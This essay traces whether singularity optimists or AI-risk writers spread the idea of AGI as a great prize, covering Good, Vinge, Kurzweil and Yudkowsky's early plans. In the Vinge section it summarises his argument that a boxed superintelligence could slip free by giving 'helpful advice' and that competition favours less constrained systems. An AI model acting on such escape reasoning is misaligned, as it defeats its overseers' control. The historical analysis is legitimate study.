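# Where the idea of AGI as a great prize came from: singularity optimists or writers on AI risk

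## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fortune (2025), in an October report on an open letter against a race to superintelligence, defined the term more strictly, as a system that could outperform all of humanity together at most cognitive tasks. It named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies pursuing superintelligence.

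A decade ago, few respectable researchers would have admitted that they wanted to build AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that pursuing it could ruin a career in 2014, when he was trying to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever (Fortune, January 2025). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg now promises hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power for superintelligence, in a statement collected in *Extinction from AI* by the campaign group ControlAI.

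One explanation is that the warnings about AGI created the idea of it as a great prize. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas of human extinction, argues this in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). "Doomers" expect AGI to kill everyone unless someone first learns to control it. Torres argues that they have done more to start the race to build it than the "accelerationists" who openly want the race to go faster. Doomers wrote the books and blog posts that made AGI a subject, ran the conferences and in some cases funded the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a milder complaint, that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped the industry along as much as anyone. On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of AI catastrophe, had in his opinion done more to accelerate AGI than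 anyone else. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post. Torres grants that Altman was partly trolling.

An anonymous blogger at try·st·imu·li accepts Torres's facts about who was involved but rejects the conclusion, arguing that optimists were already promoting AGI. According to the blogger, AGI had been a familiar idea for decades before there were any doomers, mostly seen as a good thing, and Yudkowsky himself began as a believer who started an institute to bring it about. Without the doomers, the blogger says, enthusiasts would still have been racing to build it. The blogger offers reasoning and no data, but does point out that Torres says too little about what would have happened without the warnings.

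The answer bears on whether people should warn the public about superintelligence, as well as on who gets historical credit for the idea. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. His post got more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). If warnings draw people into building superintelligence, an audience that large is a problem for everyone who spreads them, but if they don't, the charge that they do is a bad reason to keep quiet.

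Warnings about AI risk may have spread the idea of AGI as a prize by convincing people that it is possible and would be enormously powerful. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post about whether talk of doom and progress in AI feed each other, joked about someone who hears that a machine smarter than humans could kill us all and thinks it sounds like a business plan. This person reasons that anything strong enough to kill everyone must be strong enough to make its owners billionaires, and that someone else will build it anyway. To react this way, a listener must also discount the danger or trust himself to handle it. An optimist's book can convince readers of AGI's possibility and power just as well, but a warning adds the thought that the wrong people might get there first. Torres thinks that thought moved many of the worried, who reasoned that if somebody is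 going to build AGI eventually, it might as well be them.

### Words with more than one meaning

Writers on all sides use "the Singularity" for different things. A wiki page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky created around 2009, follows him in separating three senses. The first is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. The second is Vernor Vinge's, in which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways we can't predict. The third is Ray Kurzweil's, a stage of accelerating technology that he dates to 2045. Yudkowsky has since advised people to forget the word, which had a much narrower meaning when he began and has picked up unsavoury connotations.

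These senses probably differ in how well they attract people to building AGI. In Kurzweil's version, a trend will deliver the future more or less regardless of who does the work. Good singles out one machine, the one that can improve its own design, and so gives readers a reason to build that machine in particular.

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Singularitarians share its enthusiasm for technology but have a narrower programme. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined "singularitarian", an existing word for people who advocated the idea of a coming singularity. By his definition, a singularitarian believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He rated people who helped only when an opportunity arose as 25% singularitarian, and those who planned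 on a full scale as 80%.

The same document contains a nearly pure form of the prize message, the claim that building AGI would bring so much value or power that it is worth pursuing above almost anything else. Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity offered the possibility of winning "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being. A quarter of a century later, the head of SoftBank, Masayoshi Son, made much the same claim at a White House announcement of new AI infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes him as saying that AGI was coming very soon, that superintelligence would follow, and that this was the start of a golden age.

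Value and power are different prizes, though, and they motivate people differently. In Yudkowsky's version, everyone shares the prize. Someone who wants a Singularity only for herself is not a singularitarian, and one member's success counts as every member's. Believers therefore have a reason to hurry but no reason to try to beat their colleagues. Power over others goes to whoever reaches AGI first, so anyone who believes in that prize has to race.

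The recruiting effect of a piece of writing is the difference it makes to how many people or how much money go into building AGI, compared with a world without that writing. A founder may have read a book, loved it and recommended it to friends, but it had no effect on him if he would have started the company anyway. The effect can also be negative, as when a warning leads would-be builders to work on safety instead or puts them off altogether. The definition covers only writing, so although Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, was an early investor in DeepMind, his money counts towards the effect of risk writing only so far as something he had read led him to invest.

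### Origin, transmission, recruitment

Asking who started the idea of AGI as a great prize combines three questions: who first described AGI that way (origin), who brought the idea to a wide audience (transmission), and whose version attracted people and money (recruitment).

The history of the term "AGI" shows how much the answers can differ. The earliest use found by anyone discussed here is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would spark a new arms race, and he wanted an international security system to prevent it.

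Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about powerful AI. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial, and that Kurzweil's phrase "strong AI" seemed insulting because it implied that all existing programs were weak. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel used it as the book's title and popularized it. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

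Altman says in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that OpenAI's pitch to its first researchers was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because the idea was heretical enough to put off 99% of people.

Gubrud was the first to use the term "AGI", in a warning. Enthusiasts for AGI then spread the term, and a company used it to recruit. Looking only for the term's first appearance would lead to Gubrud, who by Goertzel's account played no part in spreading it. The promise behind the term may have spread differently, but the first person to write about that promise could also be someone no AGI builder ever read.

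Both sides shift between these questions. Torres moves from the popularising of AGI (transmission) to the founding and funding of companies (recruitment) as though the first proved the second. The blogger answers a charge about recruitment with a fact about origin, that optimism about AGI long predates Yudkowsky's worries. This doesn't answer the charge, because an idea can exist for decades without moving anyone to act.

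### Four candidate answers

The singularity optimists may deserve most of the credit, or blame, for the idea of AGI as a great prize. On this view, they published the idea, it attracted the people trying to build AGI, and the writers on AI risk later adopted it and added a warning that ambitious readers could ignore.

Torres is the clearest advocate of the opposite answer, that it belongs mainly to the risk writers, and says that without them there would probably be no AGI race now. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar-sounding claim for a different reason. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he calls the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists because the national security establishment "owns" the subject of existential risk, so talk of doom tends to put it in charge of AI. The post also quotes a LessWrong insider's view that the safety community had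 a substantial part in founding the leading laboratories. Cowen's argument does not depend on what any founder read, so evidence about founders' reading does not affect it.

Both literatures may also descend from a single source. Torres holds this view too. In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a single set of values lies behind much of the drive to build AGI. The acronym covers seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism and singularitarianism to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia, in a popular account of the paper, says that they share founders, funders and ancestry, but fairly cautions that many AI researchers have never heard of them. A commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post made the same point about Legg, who he thought was more a product of the milieu that produced LessWrong than a convert of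 early LessWrong. The common-source view is hard to reconcile with Torres's article in Salon, because if optimists and doomers share a source, it is difficult to say that the doomers in particular did the damage.

The remaining answer is that the idea came from neither group, and that technical progress and the prospect of commercial return would have been enough without their writing. Several of the same commenters lean this way. One holds that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later, and another that people will now pursue it for profit, power and status whatever anyone writes. A third compares blaming the writers to blaming Einstein's 1905 relativity paper for Hiroshima.

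A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Overdetermination occurs when two causes were each enough to produce an outcome, so removing either one changes little. If optimist writing and the hope of profit were each enough to produce the laboratories, then neither had much recruiting effect by the definition above. The same could be true of optimist writing and risk writing.

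The answers may apply to different years. One commenter on that thread believes doom writing mattered historically but is confused about how much it matters now that there is so much money to be made. A writer who decisively influenced a handful of people in 2010 could have had no influence on the thousands who came later.

### Sorting texts by what they recommend

In this report, a text counts as optimist writing if its main recommendation is to welcome or hasten AGI, whatever dangers it describes, and as risk writing if its main recommendation is caution, whatever benefits it describes.

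The labels apply to texts rather than authors because authors' positions change. In 2000 Yudkowsky defined a singularitarian as one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity; in 2023 he wrote in Time that governments should shut down the large computer farms that produce the most powerful AI. ControlAI sets two of Altman's statements side by side, one calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, the other calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company before anything else. Elon Musk signed an open letter for a six-month pause early in 2023 and announced his own AI company four months later. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky does not yet count as evidence for either group, because Altman did not say which of Yudkowsky's writings had got people interested in AGI. Sorting by author would have counted it for the risk writers.

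Most texts mention both danger and benefit, so we also can't classify a text by whether it mentions one or the other. *The Singularitarian Principles* concedes that superintelligences may have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and may break us up for "spare atoms", but it still urges readers to build them. Gubrud's paper calls for restraint, though he grants that a golden age of plenty seems possible.

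The rule counts "Build it first, and carefully, before someone careless does" as optimist writing because its main recommendation is to build, even where fear was the motive. A defender of Torres could fairly object that this assigns to the optimists some of what frightened people wrote. The alternative is to sort by motive, which is much harder to establish. The rule also leaves open what readers did with a text, as it should, because the dispute is over whether readers of warnings ignored the advice and kept the idea of AGI as a prize.

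### What each kind of evidence can show

The texts can show who described the prize early and in what words, but not who read them. Founders' testimony can show which writers the founders remember or choose to credit, though it should be discounted for faulty memory, flattery and, in Altman's case, mischief. The pitches made to investors and recruits, compared with the sums invested and the careers that followed, can show which version of the prize people had heard when they committed themselves. Counts of AGI projects and surveys of researchers can show whether more people entered the field after a particular book or after a technical advance, though several things usually happened in the same year. Experiments that show people optimistic or cautionary messages can isolate the effect of the message, but most participants are not in a position to found a laboratory. Only counterfactual argument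 addresses the recruiting effect directly, and it depends most heavily on the judgement of the person making it.

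## What I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge wrote, 1959 to 1993

Four questions help compare what people wrote about AGI in different decades. Does the author present the machine as a great prize? Does he describe a danger from the machine itself? Does he describe a race, in which other people will build the machine if his readers don't? Does he tell readers to build it?

Someone who fears the machine has a reason to leave it alone, but someone who also expects a rival to build it has a reason to build it first. Torres blames the risk writers for spreading this reasoning. Whether an author advises building the machine is a separate question, because an author can describe an enormous prize and still advise against pursuing it.

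### An explosion with two possible endings

Irving John Good was a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM's research centre in New York State, mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and about how closely the designer of a thinking machine should copy the brain. IBM issued the written version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the following June. Near the end, Good described what a successful machine would lead to.

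Good wrote in 1959 that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would be developed within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

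Good therefore described the prize and the danger in the same sentence. He mentioned no race and did not quite tell anyone to build the machine, but he did recommend research. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He thought it was especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Under the rule used here, the lecture counts as optimist writing because it recommends more AI research, but a frightened reader could have accepted its argument as easily as an enthusiastic one.

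The idea that AI could be dangerous predates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage.

By 1962 Good was more cheerful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in a book he edited called *The Scientist Speculates*, he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one that matched the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, medicine and other pressing fields would make "giant strides every month", and people might no longer do the leading research.

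Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reports that Good put the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good called it cheap at the price, and added that his estimate might be too high.

The dangers in this essay are mostly side effects of success. With disease gone there would be too many people, and the robots that the main machines designed would put many of them out of work. The machines would then need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they had caused. Good also worried that separate machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference,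 possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He thought this could lead to world government.

The essay has two rival builders, but neither loses anything by coming second, so they are not in a race in the sense that matters here. The essay is partly a joke ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but Good evidently took the forecast seriously enough to give it a date and a price.

### The 1965 paper and its missing condition

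*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), his best-known text, grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is closer to a call to build one than anything in the earlier texts.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He took for granted that each round of improvement wouldn't get so much harder that the process stalled. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence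 might have a ceiling, and thought it more likely than not that there was none.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money, which would put the prize just beyond human level.

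In a section headed "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", Good estimated what such a machine would be worth. He started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine, he argued, would by definition be worth far more. Since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested a value of one "megakeynes", which is a million times the value of Keynes, or £100 quadrillion. The unit is a joke, but Good said the remarks around it seemed to him "very real and urgent".

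Good concedes in the same sentence that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might be worth a megakeynes, or it might cost one, because the human race might become redundant. So even this estimate, which looks like the purest statement of a prize before the 1990s, includes the danger.

In the paper's most famous line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from that book, he takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine,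 and that they would have to learn how from the machine itself. The website organism.earth, for example, omits the condition and ends the sentence at "ever make" with a full stop.

Careless quotation is only part of the explanation, because Good himself left out the condition when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. He wrote there that the machine would be the last invention man need make, since it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He also judged it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Anybody who read only the conclusions would have learned about the prize without the warning.

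Cutting the condition from Good's sentence removes the point that everything depends on control, a problem nobody had solved, and leaves the prize message. The optimists, like anyone else, could get that message by shortening his sentence and did not need to write a separate text.

### Good's change of mind

Good pushed back his forecasts over time. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. He also grew more concerned with the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he emphasised both the machine's promise and its dangers, and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

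Good's views changed more at the end of his career. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he quoted the opening claim of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition meant that we could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he called us lemmings.

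Barrat found the note among papers that Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him after Good's death. Until then he had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Pendleton knew it existed. He quotes the passage at length, so there is little reason to doubt what it says. Since almost nobody had seen the note, it can't have influenced anyone until he published it.

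Barrat presents this as a U-turn, which is right about Good's advice but less so about the danger, since Good had already written of extermination in 1959. His view of rivalry changed most. In 1962 he wrote that the American and Russian machines would make friends and bring about world government. By 1998 he thought rivalry between nations made disaster unavoidable, and he no longer told anyone to build the machines.

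### Vinge's avalanche

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the Singularity in print. He made the full case in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and *Whole Earth Review* magazine published a slightly different version that year.

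Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and gave exact years because AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades. Vinge based his confidence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their machines, or from biologists improving the human brain.

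Vinge quoted Good at length, including his condition that the machine be docile, and then objected that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The criticism is slightly unfair to what Good wrote in 1959, which Vinge did not cite, but it fits the 1965 paper well, because there Good asked what the machine would be worth to us and so assumed that it would be ours.

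Vinge took seriously the chance that machine intelligence was impossible, or that brains were so much more powerful than computers that progress in computing would run out before machines caught up. But if the Singularity could happen, he thought it would. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he wrote, work towards it would continue. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

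By 1993, Vinge had described the race in full. He had supplied the premise of the reasoning that Torres complains about, that somebody will build the machine anyway, but he did not conclude that his readers should build it first.

Vinge was just as doubtful that people could control such a machine. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that they could confine superhuman machines physically, or bind them with rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited contact with the outside, by jailers who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner was about half a minute for them. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one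 without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models.

Vinge's most seductive lines come immediately after this argument. He granted that the dream of a safely obedient machine was a wonderful one. It would be a willing slave with a thousand times your abilities, able to satisfy every safe wish and still have nearly all its time free. The universe would be full of "benevolent gods", and he might wish to become one himself. Read alone, the passage describes the prize as well as anyone did, but Vinge had just given reasons to think competition would prevent this outcome.

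Vinge then wrote that the post-human era could be pretty bad. Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. Thinking about how people treat animals, he imagined minds equal to ours serving as components inside larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. Even his best case troubled him. In it, humans became their own successors, lived as long as the universe allowed and remembered where they had come from. But he thought that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and that it might eventually have little fellow-feeling left for the person it started as.

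Vinge's recommendations were modest. He thought people could not prevent the Singularity but, as its initiators, might influence how it began, and he compared it to an avalanche set off by small things. He favoured "intelligence amplification", the use of computers, networks and better interfaces to make people more capable, though he said he did not want AI research to have less money. The projects he listed included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer than AI, but in the end he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that it could produce a rather sinister elite.

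### Two reluctant optimists

By this report's rule, the 1965 paper is clearly optimist writing, because in it Good advises building an ultraintelligent machine early. The 1959 lecture and the 1962 essay are also optimist writing, but less strongly so. The 1998 note contains no advice, and Good was a pessimist by then.

Vinge is harder to classify. He spoke of his own "rampant technological optimism", but in the same sentence he wished he could view these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, and his paper's subtitle is about how to survive. Yet he also said that his projects would advance us toward the Singularity, and he defended the funding of AI. The rule puts him narrowly among the optimists, though someone who gave more weight to his search for a safer path could reasonably put him among the risk writers. If his paper is a warning, then a warning contained an early and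 vivid statement of "someone else will get there first", which supports Torres. If it is optimist writing, then the optimists were spreading the idea of a race as well as a prize.

People with different purposes have cited Good too. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, credits him with the idea of the Singularity, which optimists later adopted. Muehlhauser, writing from within the AI risk movement, put the 1959 passage in his timeline under the need for superintelligent machines to have goals friendly to humans. Both are fair readings of the same few paragraphs.

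Good stated the prize and the warning in the same sentence, which counts against the view that optimists invented the prize and risk writers later added the warning. The blogger who answered Torres is right that optimism about AGI is decades old, but warnings about it are just as old. The texts from this period fit best with the view that both later literatures drew on a common source, with optimists keeping the prize and risk writers keeping the warning.

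### Decades without a laboratory

Good described the prize in 1965, with a definition, an argument, a probability and a price, but decades passed before anyone founded a company to build AGI. This suggests that a description of the prize was not enough to recruit people.

Hardly anyone may have noticed Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list only five discussions of the intelligence explosion between it and Vinge's 1993 paper, two of them by Good. They don't claim the list is complete, but it suggests a very small literature. If few people read Good's paper, its reception tells us little about whether it would have persuaded a wider audience.

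Others were optimistic about thinking machines independently of Good, and their optimism reached much larger audiences. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. In 1970 *Life* magazine told its readers that researchers agreed such a machine was coming and could "wipe out war and poverty". Muehlhauser, who collected these forecasts, warns that the *Life* article is full of errors and that Minsky angrily denied the words it attributed to him. Even so, the article presented AI to the public as a great prize, whether or not the scientists had said so.

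According to Muehlhauser, by the early to middle 1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be, and after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding around that time, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how deep the slump went, and Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But the boom was in expert systems, programs that did one specialised job. One of them configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

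So investors were willing to pay for AI in the 1980s, and they paid for the kind that worked. This supports the view that technical progress and the prospect of profit matter more than anybody's writing, but it doesn't settle the matter, because even a reader whom Good had completely convinced could have done almost nothing about it in those years. As late as 1992, Vinge reports, most participants at a workshop on how to build a thinking machine thought that computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power. The long gap shows that writing cannot draw people into a project they have no means of starting. It doesn't show whether the same text, or a later one that repeated it, made a difference once the means existed, and this is true of warnings as well as promises.

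Good did not expect his paper to raise the money. He thought it unlikely that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and suspected that even this would be hard to get without building the machine first. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He expected large grants to come after people and computers working closely together had done something impressive, by about 1980, but he had the date wrong.

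## Kurzweil, the transhumanists and the risk writers, 1996 to 2014

Good expected people to make bold claims about ultraintelligent machines before anyone paid for one, and much of that talk came from transhumanists. The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957, and Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists, in 1988, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Extropians believed that intelligence, order and lifespan could grow without limit, and that pessimism tends to be self-fulfilling. One of them, Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991.

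Two members of this small community, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, later became the best-known writers on AI risk. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In these years the same people sometimes wrote both the celebrations and the warnings, a few years apart. But Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines for the blind and music synthesisers, was the one who brought transhumanist hopes to a mass readership.

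### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil argued that technology improves at an accelerating rate because people use each generation of tools to make the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns. His main evidence was the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, which he traced from 1900 through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each kind of hardware neared its limits, another replaced it, so the number kept rising.

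Kurzweil gave the law a mathematical form in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In it, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, because people who know more build better computers. He also assumed that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because people use computers to design computers. These assumptions give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. He added that the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around mid-century and every year by the century's end.

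He got his dates by extending this curve. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain, at 20 million billion calculations per second, by about 2019. By 2029, he expected a $1,000 computer to match a thousand brains, and machines to pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that they were human. In 2005 he kept 2029 for the Turing test and predicted the Singularity for 2045.

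Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing power of machines with that of human brains. He now put one brain at 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion people would have 10^26 between them. By 2045, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy 10^26, and a year's spending of a trillion dollars would therefore add a billion times the computing power of the whole human race. Growth of this kind never becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equations alone don't determine a year. Kurzweil chose the year in which the ratio looked large enough to count as a break in history.

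The weakest step in the argument is the one from cheap hardware to a machine that thinks, because computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil expected scientists to fill the gap by scanning the brain and copying its methods. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) disagreed. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and would not be solved by Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of components on chips.

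Kurzweil promised that people would merge with their machines, in part through tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain, and that illness and ageing would end. He expected intelligence to eventually spread out from Earth and, as he liked to put it, "wake up" the universe. In his account, people themselves become the superintelligence of 2045, so there is no separate machine to win or to fear.

Kurzweil did write about the dangers. His 1999 book included a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how people might drift into dependence on machines until they could no longer switch them off. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in an advance copy and found it persuasive before he learned who had written it. He told the story in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, and urged people to give up the most dangerous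 lines of research. Joy was one of the first prominent technologists to respond publicly to the book, and he responded with alarm. He is only one reader, but his response shows that an optimist's book can turn people against the technology it promotes.

Kurzweil answered Joy in 2005. He thought that nothing could give absolute protection against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence will get round any barrier a lesser one devises. Yet he advised continuing the work. Giving up whole fields, he argued, would take a totalitarian government, deprive people of cures and drive the research underground, where the least responsible would do it. He accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and for AI he trusted open markets, where users have to accept each small step.

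### Yudkowsky's plan to hurry

Unlike Kurzweil, who described a trend, Yudkowsky wanted a project to reach the Singularity. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced two new web pages to a mailing list, saying they were of interest to all humans on Earth. One contained what he called, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how to reach the Singularity. The central idea is a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. The plan was meant to bring about the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Yudkowsky wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

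Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, and not because of rival laboratories. He expected it to produce weapons that could sterilise the Earth, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that.

He also thought that no single project could afford to write a mind, so volunteers would build the core program as free software, and an industry would grow up around it. The industry would sell AI that helped programmers, first by finding errors in their code. He avoided the old promise to replace human experts, which he called a minefield. Information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, he noted, so cutting the cost of software would bring in enough profit to pay for better and better AI.

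The plan's recruiting strategy was to reach internet tycoons and programmers with the full case for the Singularity, and science fiction fans and readers of *Wired* with a gentler one. Yudkowsky wanted rich believers in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If the government tried to regulate AI, he was ready to fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He considered whether it was wise to spread such a powerful idea and decided that "if we don't spread it, someone else will".

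Torres attributes much the same thought to frightened people who decided to build AGI before anyone worse could. Yudkowsky reasoned this way about spreading the idea in 1999, when he was an optimist and not yet frightened of AI. His 1999 text comes closer than any other from these years to a programme for drawing talent and money into AGI. Altman's remark about how much Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI would fit that text at least as well as it fits his later warnings.

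Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build the seed AI, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made their money on the internet. He soon marked much of the plan as obsolete, because he now thought a small private team could do the work in three stages, without an industry or volunteers. The investor Peter Thiel's gifts came years later, though Globaia's timeline lists more than $1.6 million from him at the founding. When Yudkowsky wrote the plan, he only hoped for support from Silicon Valley millionaires.

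### The turn to caution

The first clear sign of a change is in the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*. Yudkowsky recalled there that he had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would be supremely ethical, and that its ethics would look like kindness and love. He still thought the first was probably true, but no longer knew about the second. He wrote that "Friendly AI" had complicated things. This was his name for an AI whose builders design its goals to be benevolent and to stay that way as it rewrites itself, which would be unnecessary if intelligence alone made a machine kind.

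His advice did not change at the same time. In the same text he wrote that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He argued that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He added that even if we knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included, building one might still be a goal everyone could share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

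His views on the machine therefore began to shift by the spring of 2001, and his work on making AGI safe also dates from that year, according to the biographical note to his 2023 article in *Time*. The change in his advice is harder to date, but it was complete by 2008, when he published a long essay on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom co-edited. He warned there that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could find another use for their atoms. He had raised the same possibility in the *Principles* but had still urged his readers to go ahead.

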